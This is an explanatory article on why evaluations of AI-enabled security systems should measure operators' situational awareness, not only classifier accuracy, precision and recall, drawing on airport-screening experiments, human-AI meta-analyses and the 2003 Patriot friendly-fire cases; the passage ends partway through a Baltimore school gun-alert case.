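# Measuring operators' situational awareness in AI-enabled security systems

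## What is operator situational awareness?

Situational awareness (SA) is a person's perception of what matters in a situation, understanding of it, and projection of what comes next. SA is a concept in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, and researchers have measured it in fighter pilots, air traffic controllers, infantry leaders and nuclear power plant crews. It also matters in security work, where border guards and soldiers at surveillance posts have to know what is happening in places they cannot see, and increasingly learn about it through software that contains machine learning models.

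The operator is the person who monitors, interprets or acts on the output of AI software during a task. An AI-enabled system consists of sensors, models, displays, procedures and people. Developers can test the model alone on recorded data, but assessing whether the operator understands the situation requires different methods. A model can score well even when the operator has badly misread the situation.

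### Endsley's three levels

Most work on situational awareness starts from a definition that Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, published in 1988. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research survey by the US National Academies, numbers the definition's three parts. Level 1 is the perception of "the elements in the environment" within a bounded space and time. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

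In a hypothetical control room, an operator on a night shift watches vessel traffic along a stretch of coast. Her screen shows radar contacts, and an AI classifier marks each vessel's track as routine or suspicious.

- **Perception (level 1).** At 02:10 she notices a small contact 12 nautical miles out. It is heading for land at 18 knots and transmits no identification signal.
- **Comprehension (level 2).** She knows that local fishing boats leave harbour at this hour and come back after dawn. She also remembers that this contact lay alongside a freighter earlier in the night. A boat that meets a freighter and then runs for the coast in the dark is behaving oddly, and it may have taken on people or goods.
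- **Projection (level 3).** At its present speed the boat will reach the shore in 40 minutes. The nearest patrol boat needs 30 minutes to get there, so she has about ten minutes in which to decide whether to send it.

Awareness can break down at any of these points. She might never notice the contact, or she might mistake it for a fishing boat. She might also recognise it as odd but misjudge how soon it will land, and so act too late.

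The model is a loop, which *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) explains with the example of an air traffic controller, whose job is similar to the vessel-traffic operator's. The controller perceives where each aircraft is, works out where it is going and how the weather affects it, and projects whether its path will cross another's. The controller then gives an instruction, the aircraft moves, and its new position has to be perceived in turn. In the invented control room, the patrol boat sets out, the suspicious contact turns back to sea, and the 40-minute forecast no longer holds. SA therefore always refers to a particular moment. This matters a great deal for scoring, because an answer that was right at 02:10 can be wrong at 02:20.

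Experience changes how people go through the loop. As Green and colleagues describe it, a novice has to search the screen, put the pieces together and work out what will happen next, all with effort, while an expert picks out the few items that matter and fills in the rest from memory. This makes experts faster, but they can miss information that contradicts what they expect, such as an aircraft whose type does not match the one on the controller's flight strip. In the control room, a veteran who has watched a thousand fishing boats may mistake a different vessel for another fishing boat without noticing the error.

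Green and colleagues call Endsley's account arguably the most frequently used model of SA. Other models exist, and researchers still dispute whether SA is a sound scientific concept, but the tests and measures in security work mostly rely on Endsley's three levels.

### Awareness depends on the operator's goals

What counts as good SA depends on the decisions an operator has to make. An officer who wants to intercept smugglers needs to know where their boat stopped, which freighter it met and where it will land. A rescue coordinator looking at the same boat needs to know how many people are aboard, how high the waves are and how long a swimmer would survive in the water. The coordinator can have excellent SA for the rescue without knowing about the freighter.

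So a tester can't score SA until someone has written down what the operator's role requires them to know. The National Academies note that systematic methods exist for deriving these requirements at each of the three levels. They also cite Endsley's definition of team SA, under which a team has SA to the degree that each member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. If the shift supervisor knows about the freighter but the operator who must call out the patrol does not, there is a gap in the team's SA.

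In an AI-enabled system, the operator also has to understand the AI, because it is part of the situation. The National Academies include the AI's status, its current and projected performance, and the information available to it, and they consider human SA of these critical for effective oversight. Suppose the classifier in the control room has lost the feed from one radar station. The operator has to notice the fault, understand that a lack of alarms from that sector is now very weak evidence that the sector is clear, and anticipate which vessels will enter it in the next half hour. An operator who knows the sea well but has a poor grasp of the classifier's state may still misinterpret the lack of alarms.

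### A good decision becomes likelier, not certain

SA is valuable because it supports decisions, but it is separate from the decision itself. Green and colleagues place it between the situation and the person's response and describe its link to performance as probabilistic. Good SA should make a good decision and a good result more likely, but it does not guarantee either.

An operator with good situational awareness (SA) can still have a bad outcome, and one with poor SA can get lucky. Suppose that on Monday night an operator understands everything about an incoming boat and calls out the patrol in time, but the patrol boat's engine fails and the smugglers land. On Tuesday night she misses a similar boat, but a patrol on its usual round happens to come across it. A tester who looked only at interceptions would rank Tuesday above Monday. Green and colleagues therefore warn against assuming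 that an operator who performed well had good SA, and they want testers to measure SA objectively and separately from performance. Because the two can differ, researchers have had to settle by experiment whether SA scores predict performance well enough to be worth collecting.

### The picture on the screen is not awareness

Security agencies use the terms "awareness picture", "operational picture" and "situational picture" for what a system displays, such as a map with contacts, tracks, alarms and reports. The operator's SA is what she knows, and the picture can be one source of that knowledge.

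The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1896 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which governs the EU's border and coast guard, defines a situational picture separately from situational awareness. A situational picture is an aggregation of near-real-time data from authorities, sensors and other sources, which staff can display and share "in order to achieve situational awareness". Situational awareness is the ability to "monitor, detect, identify, track and understand" unlawful activity across borders, so that any response is well founded and fewer migrants die. This definition is less useful for measurement than Endsley's because it does not specify whether the ability belongs to one operator or to a whole authority, and it has no explicit counterpart to projection.

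People in the field often use the term more loosely. "Situational awareness system" is a common name for software that produces a picture, and *State-of-the-Art in Human-Centric Studies of AI-Enhanced Situational Awareness...* (Salmela, Okkonen and Heikkiniemi, 2025) uses it for the AI-based tools whose research it reviews. The name can lead people to assume that an agency acquires awareness by installing the software.

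An operator's situational awareness can differ from what her display shows. The display may be complete and correct while she has taken in only a handful of its sixty contacts. She may also know more than it shows, for example if a fisherman has just phoned to report a boat without lights. If the display is wrong, she may read it accurately and still be wrong about the sea. The National Academies warn that adversaries may tamper with the data that flow into a system, sometimes subtly, and that this can damage the accuracy of human SA. A tester therefore has to compare the operator's knowledge with ground truth, the verified state of the situation, rather than with the display.

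Operator situational awareness is different from "situational awareness" in writing about language models, where the phrase means a model's understanding of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested or in real use (see *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025, and *AI Awareness*, 2025).

### How developers score a model

To test the vessel classifier, its developers need labelled data, meaning recorded tracks for which somebody has already established whether the vessel was suspicious. They run the classifier on the recordings and compare each output with the label. A result is positive if the classifier marks the vessel as suspicious and negative if it marks the vessel as routine. It is true if the label agrees and false if it doesn't, so there are four possible results. The table gives invented counts for a test on 1,000 tracks, of which 200 belong to suspicious vessels.

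| | Label: suspicious | Label: routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier output: suspicious** | 180 true positives (TP) | 40 false positives (FP) |
| **Classifier output: routine** | 20 false negatives (FN) | 760 true negatives (TN) |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a miss. The three usual model metrics are fractions calculated from the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

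**Accuracy** is the share of all outputs that are correct:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = (180 + 760) / 1,000 = 94%

**Precision** is the share of the classifier's alarms that are correct:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 180 / 220 ≈ 82%

**Recall** is the share of the suspicious vessels for which the classifier raises an alarm:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 180 / 200 = 90%

Developers usually report precision and recall together because it is easy to raise one at the expense of the other. A classifier that marked every vessel as suspicious would have 100% recall but be useless. All three figures hold only for the recordings in the test, and precision in particular can be far lower at sea if suspicious vessels are rarer there than in the test data.

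### Scoring outputs and scoring knowledge

Salmela and colleagues observe that evaluations of security systems often rely on accuracy, precision and recall. They argue that focusing on the algorithms alone is unlikely to reveal whether operators' situational awareness has improved, because it leaves out the interaction between person and system. The three metrics measure the algorithm's performance rather than the operator's awareness, so refining them or adding a fourth of the same kind would not solve the problem.

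A model metric compares outputs with labels, so a developer can compute the 94% without an operator. An SA measure compares what a person knows at a given moment with the facts of the situation at that moment. Testers can test this most directly with a probe, a question about the current situation that they ask the operator during the task. They score the answer against ground truth. At 02:15 in the invented control room, they might ask which contact will reach the shore first, whether that contact has met another vessel tonight, and which radar stations are feeding the classifier. The labels in the classifier's test set don't cover these facts, because they record only whether each vessel was suspicious.

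The two kinds of score can move in opposite directions for the same boat. If the classifier marks the incoming boat as suspicious, the developers count a true positive, but an operator who is busy with a ferry in difficulty and never looks at the alarm cannot answer any questions about the boat. If the classifier marks it as routine, the developers count a false negative and recall goes down, but an operator who saw the boat leave the freighter can still tell a tester where it is, what it is probably doing and when it will land.

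## What do accuracy, precision and recall leave out?

The classifier in the invented control room scored 94% accuracy on a test set in which one vessel in five was suspicious. Developers fill test sets with suspicious vessels because they need enough of them to estimate recall. In real traffic, perhaps one vessel in a thousand deserves a second look, so most of the alerts the operator gets will be wrong.

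### When suspicious vessels are rare

Suppose the developers have improved the classifier since that test. Its recall is still 90%, but its false-positive rate, the share of routine vessels it wrongly marks as suspicious, has fallen from 5% to 2%. Its precision on the old test set would now be 92%. The control room then runs it on 10,000 tracks, of which 10 belong to vessels of real interest. All these figures are invented.

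| | Of real interest (10) | Routine (9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 9 | about 200 |
| **No alert** | 1 | about 9,790 |

Accuracy is (9 + 9,790) / 10,000, or about 98%. Precision is 9 / 209, or 4.3%. The operator gets about 22 false alarms for every real one, even though the developers can truthfully report a precision of 92% for the same classifier.

The classifier is the same in both cases, and only the mix of vessels differs. If r is recall, f the false-positive rate and p the prevalence (the share of vessels that are of real interest), then

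precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Precision is 92% at a prevalence of p = 0.2 and 4.3% at p = 0.001. For half of the alerts to be correct at the lower prevalence, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one false alarm in about 1,100 routine tracks.

Accuracy is even less informative here. A program that never raised an alert would miss all 10 vessels that weren't routine, but it would be right about the 9,990 that were. Its accuracy would be 99.9%, which is higher than the classifier's.

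Airport security has the same problem. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes how airports project recorded images of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and run covert tests, partly because real threats are scarce. Even with these additions, only 1% to 2% of images contain real or simulated explosives. Automated explosives detection raises false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags. For a detector that catches 86% of explosives and has a false-positive rate of 20%, the formula gives a precision of 4% to 8% at that prevalence.

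### One model, two displays

Even a precision figure that is right for the traffic at sea describes only the alerts. It doesn't cover what the operator does with them, or whether she finds the vessels for which there was no alert. A simple formula adds her to the calculation:

joint detection = r·a + (1 − r)·u

Here a is the chance that the operator acts on a correct alert, and u is the chance that she finds a vessel unaided when the classifier has missed it. The first term covers the vessels that the classifier catches, and the second covers those it misses.

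Imagine that the control room tries the classifier with two displays. The map display puts each alert on the vessel itself, next to its track for the night. The operator acts on 95% of correct alerts, but she has got used to looking where the alerts are, and she finds only 30% of the vessels that the classifier misses. The list display prints alerts in a column beside the chart. She overlooks or dismisses many of them and acts on 60%, though she scans the chart more herself and finds half of the missed vessels. With these invented figures:

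- **Map display:** 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5%
- **List display:** 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 59%

Accuracy, precision and recall are identical in both cases, so a developer who looked only at them would miss a gap of nearly 30 percentage points.

Under the formula, each extra point of recall adds a − u points to joint detection, because the operator finds a vessel with probability a when the model alerts her to it and u when it doesn't. If the developers raise recall from 90% to 95%, joint detection rises by 3.25 points with the map display but by only half a point with the list display, where the operator is nearly as likely to find a vessel without an alert as with one.

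Joint detection needs a matching figure for false alarms, which has the same form. An operator who sent a patrol boat after every alert would have a = 1 but would waste about 200 patrols. The formula also measures only the operator's actions, so it doesn't separate failures of perception from failures of comprehension, which call for different remedies.

In research on automated aids, this formula is part of the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes it as the usual account of how people use yes-or-no advice. In this model, the operator requires less evidence to call something a threat if the aid has raised an alarm, and more if it has not.

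In one experiment, changing the display affected people's accuracy even though the model stayed the same. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 363 online participants each sorted ten e-mails into legitimate and fraudulent. The model was right about eight of the ten. People without help got 76% right, people who saw only the model's verdict got 81%, and people who also saw the features behind it, such as time pressure or a request to open an attachment, got 83%. The difference between the two aided groups was not statistically significant overall, but on the two e-mails that the model got wrong, people got 55% right with the verdict alone and 68% with the features. Because these were only a fifth of the e-mails, a tester who reported only joint accuracy would have missed the main benefit of the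 better display.

### What airport screeners do with alarms

The best security evidence on a and u comes from airport X-ray screening, where researchers have tested professionals on realistic images. The aid in these experiments draws a red frame around anything in a bag that might be explosive, and the screener decides whether the bag needs a search.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 screeners and analysed the results of 98. Each screener looked at 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb built into an electronic device. The simulated aid drew a frame around 12 of the 16 bombs, a recall of 75%, and raised 34 false alarms. One group saw the devices in separate trays, and another saw them inside packed bags. A third group saw the trays without the aid.

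| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's recall (r) | 75% | 75% |
| Screeners acted on a correct alarm (a) | 58% | 46% |
| Screeners found a bomb with no alarm (u) | 40% | 18% |
| Joint detection, from the formula | about 54% | about 39% |

The aid's scores are the same in both columns, but joint detection differs by about 15 points. Both joint detection figures are well below the 75% that the aid found by itself. Screeners with trays found more bombs with the aid than without it, but they overruled it in many cases where it was right.

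The figures for u are less certain, because each screener saw only four bombs without an alarm. Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses to automation bias, here the tendency to assume a bag is safe because the aid gave no alarm. But bombs in packed bags are also hard to see, and the experiment had no unaided group for packed bags, so we can't tell how many of those bombs the screeners would have missed without the aid.

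When trained professionals ignore a correct alarm, the usual explanation is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms stop responding to alarms. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave each of 122 screeners one of three simulated aids. CASRA lists the aids' settings and the share of all alarms, true or false, that screeners acted on.

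| Aid | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in use at the time | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

Screeners' compliance followed precision closely. The first and last aids in the table differed widely in recall, but they had the same precision, and screeners acted on about the same share of their alarms. According to the study's abstract, precision together with a measure of how well the aid separates threats from harmless items is a more valid description of an aid than accuracy alone.

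The match between the last two columns is weaker evidence for the cry-wolf effect than it looks, because a perfect screener, who confirmed every true alarm and dismissed every false one, would also act on 30% of alarms when 30% of them are true. Screeners' responses to true alarms are more telling. With the aid that had a 20% false-positive rate, they dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. They confirmed a larger share of the correct alarms on complete bombs, although the aid's precision was the same. So the difficulty of the target matters as well as the number of false alarms. The 2022 results are consistent with this. With the same aid and the same rate of false alarms, screeners ignored 42% of true alarms on devices in trays and 54% on devices in bags.

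The screeners prevented needless searches by overruling the aid. CASRA reports that they cleared most of its false alarms, so the rate of needless searches was about the same with all three aids. They also acted on true alarms more often than on false ones, which means they weren't ignoring alarms at random.

These experiments probably understate the effect of false alarms in real work. A precision of 0.3 is several times what the same detector would have at a checkpoint, where threats are rarer. If screeners respond less to alarms when fewer of them are true, the experiments will overestimate a.

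### Equal scores, different mistakes

Three years later the pattern partly reversed. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, recruited 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. The aid again framed 75% of the bombs, but the screeners found 90% to 93%. Even if they acted on every correct alarm, they must also have found at least 60% of the bombs that the aid missed, compared with 18% and 40% in the 2022 study. These bombs were not built into laptops or kettles, and trained screeners can recognise the parts of an ordinary bomb. The aid was also right in 48 of its 80 alarms, a precision of 60%. Because the type of bomb and the aid's precision both differed from the earlier study, the comparison can't show which of them explains the higher detection rate.

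The experiment's main purpose was to compare kinds of false alarm. Every group worked with an aid that made 48 correct and 32 incorrect alarms, so its recall and precision in detecting explosives were the same for all groups. For one group, all the incorrect alarms fell on harmless bags. For another, they were all miscues, meaning that the bag contained a gun or a knife but the aid framed something else. For the last group, half of the incorrect alarms were miscues. The miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher in the groups with miscues. The differences were smaller and less consistent for guns, which are easier to spot.

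Precision doesn't measure what a false positive distracts the operator from. The developers of an explosives detector count a frame around a harmless object as a false positive whatever else is in the bag, but that frame can draw the screener's eye away from a knife. In the invented control room, a false alert on a trawler would affect the classifier's precision equally whether it wasted only a minute or came while a small boat was leaving a freighter at the other end of the chart.

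Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second search, whatever the screener thinks of the image. This would set a to 1 in the formula. With the 2022 values and u unchanged, joint detection would rise from 54% to 85% for devices in trays and from 39% to about 80% for devices in bags. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2018) found that sending alarmed bags straight to a search gave better detection but slightly more false alarms than letting screeners judge the alarms on screen.

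Whether this works elsewhere depends on how much work a check takes. An airport can search one bag in twenty by hand, but a coastguard with one patrol boat can't send it out 209 times to find nine suspicious vessels. The coastal operator has to judge the alerts herself, so her situational awareness still has to be measured.

### How good could the pair be?

A joint detection rate of 88.5% sounds respectable, but to judge it one needs to know what a person and a model could achieve together at their best. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people and machines separate signals from noise, provides a benchmark. It first combines detection and false alarms in one measure of sensitivity:

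d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and 5 is close to perfect. Unlike recall, d′ does not go up just because someone raises more alarms. The invented classifier, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, has a d′ of about 3.3.

For two sources of judgement that meet certain conditions, the best possible result is

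d′(joint) = √(d′(human)² + d′(model)²)

If the operator alone would catch 70% of suspicious vessels and raise a false alarm on 5% of routine ones, her d′ is about 2.2 and the joint optimum is about 4.0. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the operator and the system together would then catch 97% of suspicious vessels. Adding a weaker partner can still improve on the stronger one's performance because some of the weaker partner's evidence is new.

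The benchmark makes four assumptions. The evidence each source receives follows normal distributions with equal spread for threats and non-threats. The two sources make their errors independently. The model outputs the strength of its evidence, not just whether to raise an alert. The person weights each source's judgement in proportion to that source's sensitivity.

Independence is the most doubtful of these in security work. A low wooden boat in heavy seas is hard for both the operator and the classifier to see. The overlap is also hard to measure, because a threat that both miss may never be discovered. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (2025) compares inspectors with a detection model on 33,819 X-ray images. Of the 8,627 images that a reviewing expert considered worth rejecting, the inspectors missed 840 and the model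 missed 339. The published table has no category for threats that both missed. There would be about 40 such images if the errors were independent, and more if inspectors and model tend to fail on the same bags. It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures how much the two complement each other.

Bartlett and McCarley used a task that came closer to the assumptions, and measured how far people fell short. In three experiments, they showed 113 adults images of blue and orange dots. On average, 52% of the dots in each image were one colour, and participants had to say which. An aid answered first. It was right 93% of the time, and the researchers told participants this in advance. Participants did 100 trials with the aid and 100 without, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

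Participants were right in about 84% of trials alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have reached 93% by copying the aid and roughly 96% by ideally combining its judgments with their own. The table gives pooled results for several rules they could have followed, showing how much higher d′ would have been under each rule than the d′ they achieved.

| Rule | Advantage over participants (d′) |
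|---|---|
| Weight both judgements ideally, using the strength of the aid's evidence | 1.00 |
| Make the best use of a yes-or-no answer | 0.69 |
| Always let the more sensitive partner decide | 0.29 |
| Follow the aid on a random 93% of trials | 0.11 |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | −0.27 |

In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, but participants did no better with the number than without it. A points system for correct answers also made little difference. According to Bartlett and McCarley, the most plausible explanation is that people rightly moved their threshold toward the aid's answer, but not far enough.

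Students sorting coloured dots differ greatly from operators in a control room, and half of the images were "signals", a proportion no coastguard will ever encounter. But the shortfall has appeared in other settings. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, replicated it with participants searching for a target in simulated baggage. In a follow-up, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley presented the aid's judgement in other ways, but participants used it no better. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people came near the optimum when the aid was hardly better than chance, and fell further short of it as the aid became more reliable. On this evidence, the better a classifier scores on its own, the less safely a tester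 can infer from that score how well the operator and classifier will perform together.

### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a broader range of tasks than the airport screening and dot-image studies. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and includes more than 100 experiments in different fields. It compared each human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They tended to gain when the humans were better than the AI and lose when the AI was better.

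The better partner's performance is a fairly low standard for comparison. It corresponds to the third rule in the dot experiments, under which the more sensitive partner always decides. The ideal combination would perform much better.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, pooling 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 effects because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents searched for, selected and coded the studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors. Although the loss relative to the better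 partner is larger than in 2024, it isn't evidence that human-AI combinations are getting worse, because the intervals overlap and the studies cover different systems and tasks.

Neither average predicts the result in a particular control room, because the experiments varied enormously and *AutoAnalysis* leaves out simple classifiers like the one on the invented coast. But both analyses show that operators can do better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose an operator catches 70% of suspicious vessels unaided and 80% with the classifier, while the classifier alone catches 90% with no more false alarms. The classifier has helped the operator, but together they miss twice as many suspicious vessels as the classifier would alone. A test that compared only aided with unaided operators would not reveal this. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where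 people and AI divided the work between them, though this is a correlation across studies and other features of those experiments may explain it.

### What model metrics are still good for

Model metrics are quick to compute once the labelled recordings exist. Developers can run a new version of the classifier on all of them overnight, and any difference in the score comes from the classifier, because the recordings haven't changed. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (Hora de Carvalho, 2024) lists comparability, reproducibility and progress tracking among the benefits of benchmarks. Tests with people take far more work. The 2022 screening study took about an hour of working time from each of 100 certified screeners and produced four observations per aided screener on bombs that the aid had missed. Such a study is impractical to repeat after every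 software update, so it makes sense to weed out poor models on recordings first.

The metrics also determine how many alerts the operator will have to deal with, and developers can calculate this before anyone sits down at a screen:

alerts = number of tracks × (r·p + f·(1 − p))

If the 10,000 invented tracks are a week's traffic and each alert takes three minutes to check, the classifier creates about ten and a half hours of checking a week. At its old false-positive rate of 5%, it would have created about 25 hours. Almost all of this time goes to checking false positives, because so few vessels are of real interest.

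Developers can usually reduce the operator's load by making the classifier stricter, which lowers recall somewhat. Suppose a stricter setting lowers recall from 90% to 80% and the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.5%. The operator would then get about 58 alerts a week, and precision would rise from 4.3% to 14%. With the list display, joint detection would improve despite the lower recall if having fewer false alarms led her to act on 62% of correct alerts instead of 60%. With the map display, joint detection would fall even if she acted on every correct alert, assuming she still found 30% of the vessels the classifier missed. The developers can calculate the number of alerts from their recordings, but to choose between the settings they need to know a and u for the display the control room uses.

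## Why must tests of security systems include the operator?

A tester cannot use recordings alone to measure how often operators act on correct alerts, or how often they find a vessel without an alert. Measuring either requires putting operators in front of the display, which researchers on security software seldom do. In August and September 2024, Salmela and colleagues searched for journal articles on situational awareness and AI in security, safety and military settings, and found 724. They screened these by title, and by abstract where the title was too vague, which left 135. They then discarded another 95, mainly because these articles assessed a model without looking at how people worked with it or whether it improved their awareness, and kept 39.

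About seven in ten of the articles that passed the first screening were later excluded, most of them because they left out the operator. The figure is rough because the search covered only English-language journal articles and would have missed conference papers and reports from military test agencies.

The review shows that operator tests are scarce, but it can't show which of them work. Although Salmela and colleagues wanted to identify how researchers measure SA and set up their tests, they report mainly word frequencies. "Sensor" appears 170 times in the articles from 2017–2020 and 407 times in those from 2021–2024, while "prediction" falls from 339 to 173. Salmela and colleagues suggest that researchers have turned from forecasting events to helping people perceive and understand them in near real time. If so, projection, the third of Endsley's levels, is getting less attention. But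 a few long articles can shift such counts, and an article can use the word "evaluation" often without measuring anyone's awareness.

### Why not just count the smugglers?

Salmela and colleagues argue against relying on model metrics alone because of two features of security work. Agencies buy systems that combine many models, and the whole system can be hard to understand even when each part is simple. A person also still has to make or supervise the decisions, because they can lead to deaths.

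This argument is convincing, and the airport experiments support it, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to measure awareness. An evaluator could instead run the control room with and without the classifier and compare how many smugglers the operators catch. In many jobs that would be the better test, but in security work it runs into several difficulties.

Targets are rare. In the invented control room, ten vessels of real interest pass in a week and the classifier misses one of them, so a four-week trial would include about four missed vessels. Operators who find 30% of such vessels would find 1.2 of the four on average, and operators who find 50% would find two, so the tester couldn't tell the two groups apart. Five probes a shift, with three shifts a day, would give 420 answers over the same four weeks. That is enough to analyse, but the answers are useful only if they are related to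 performance.

Ground truth is also incomplete, because a coastguard boards very few of the boats it sees. If the operator and the classifier both miss a smuggler, the log records a routine track, so live results make both look more accurate than they are. On a live shift, a tester can check whether the operator knows which radar stations are working, but not whether she has correctly judged a boat that nobody ever inspects. Testing that judgement requires a simulation or an exercise with a hired boat, where the tester knows the answer in advance.

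Smugglers also adapt. If patrols keep stopping boats that transmit no identification signal, the next crew may transmit a fishing boat's signal. The system's recall on last year's recordings only measures how well it detects last year's tactics. Until the developers have collected examples of the new tactic, they have to rely on the operator to notice it, and a test made up entirely of familiar tactics would not show whether she can.

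Finally, some operators have very little time. The coastal operator had ten minutes to decide about the patrol boat, but an air-defence crew may have less than one. Nobody can investigate an alert from scratch in under a minute, so the crew's decision depends heavily on what they knew before the alert appeared. Outcomes are also a bad way to discover that they knew too little, because somebody may be dead by then.

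### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Software in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system classifies objects in the air by programmed criteria rather than machine learning. Its crews supervise this automated classifier much as the vessel-traffic operator does. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were aircraft, and three aircrew died. The software had classified one, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

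By the usual scores, Patriot did superbly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If each sortie counts as one friendly track and each engagement as a positive result, then:

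- recall = 9 / 9 = 100%
- precision = 9 / 11 ≈ 82%
- false-positive rate = 2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005%
- accuracy = (9 + 40,998) / 41,009 ≈ 99.995%

These figures are crude, because one aircraft could pass many batteries and the engagements reflect the crews' decisions as well as the software's. But they show that people can die even when the error rate is very small. With some 60 batteries deployed, the Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

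*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the Patriot system, describes a series of operational tests in which the software misclassified tracks. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but this was "never verified empirically during testing". A model metric gives the error rate, but to learn how many of those errors a crew would catch, the Army would have had to present crews with misclassified tracks and observe their responses.

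The Tornado's case suggests why operators might not catch many of a system's errors. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar showed the battery's crew an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The classification criteria were very broad, covering missiles available worldwide and not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew interrogated the track with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio system that lets an aircraft answer a challenge automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because its IFF had lost power. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but it hadn't loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion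 through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider air picture.

The Ministry of Defence estimates that the operators had about a minute to decide. Hawley gives less than ten seconds, perhaps because he was timing a different interval. If they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

In Endsley's terms, the crew perceived the symbol on the screen but misunderstood what it stood for, and so projected an impact that was never going to happen. Probes in a realistic exercise could have exposed this kind of gap beforehand. A tester might have asked the crew which friendly aircraft were due back through the sector or which IFF codes the battery had loaded, which a test of the classifier's accuracy would not cover.

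Measuring whether crews followed procedure wouldn't have helped. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that, after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, "some skills necessary to maintain situational awareness have atrophied".

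Poor awareness was one cause among several. The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the aircraft's assigned route, and the Defense Science Board put the failings of IFF first. Hawley also wrote with hindsight. An SA test therefore might not have saved the three aircrew. Still, the case shows that the Army relied on operators to make up for a known software fault without checking whether they could.

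It also shows that testing with operators isn't enough if nobody has to act on the results. Hawley's team took part in a 2006 test of revised Patriot software. Simulated fratricides were still far too common, but the request to release the software mostly left out these human problems. The Army's independent evaluator could insist on a repair plan for faulty equipment, but had no authority to demand one for inadequate training.

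### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Baltimore County Public Schools, a Maryland school district, uses software from Omnilert to look for guns in footage from more than 7,000 cameras. When the software raises an alert, the district's safety staff confirm or cancel it. On 20 October 2025, the software raised an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School who had been eating a bag of crisps. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

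| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

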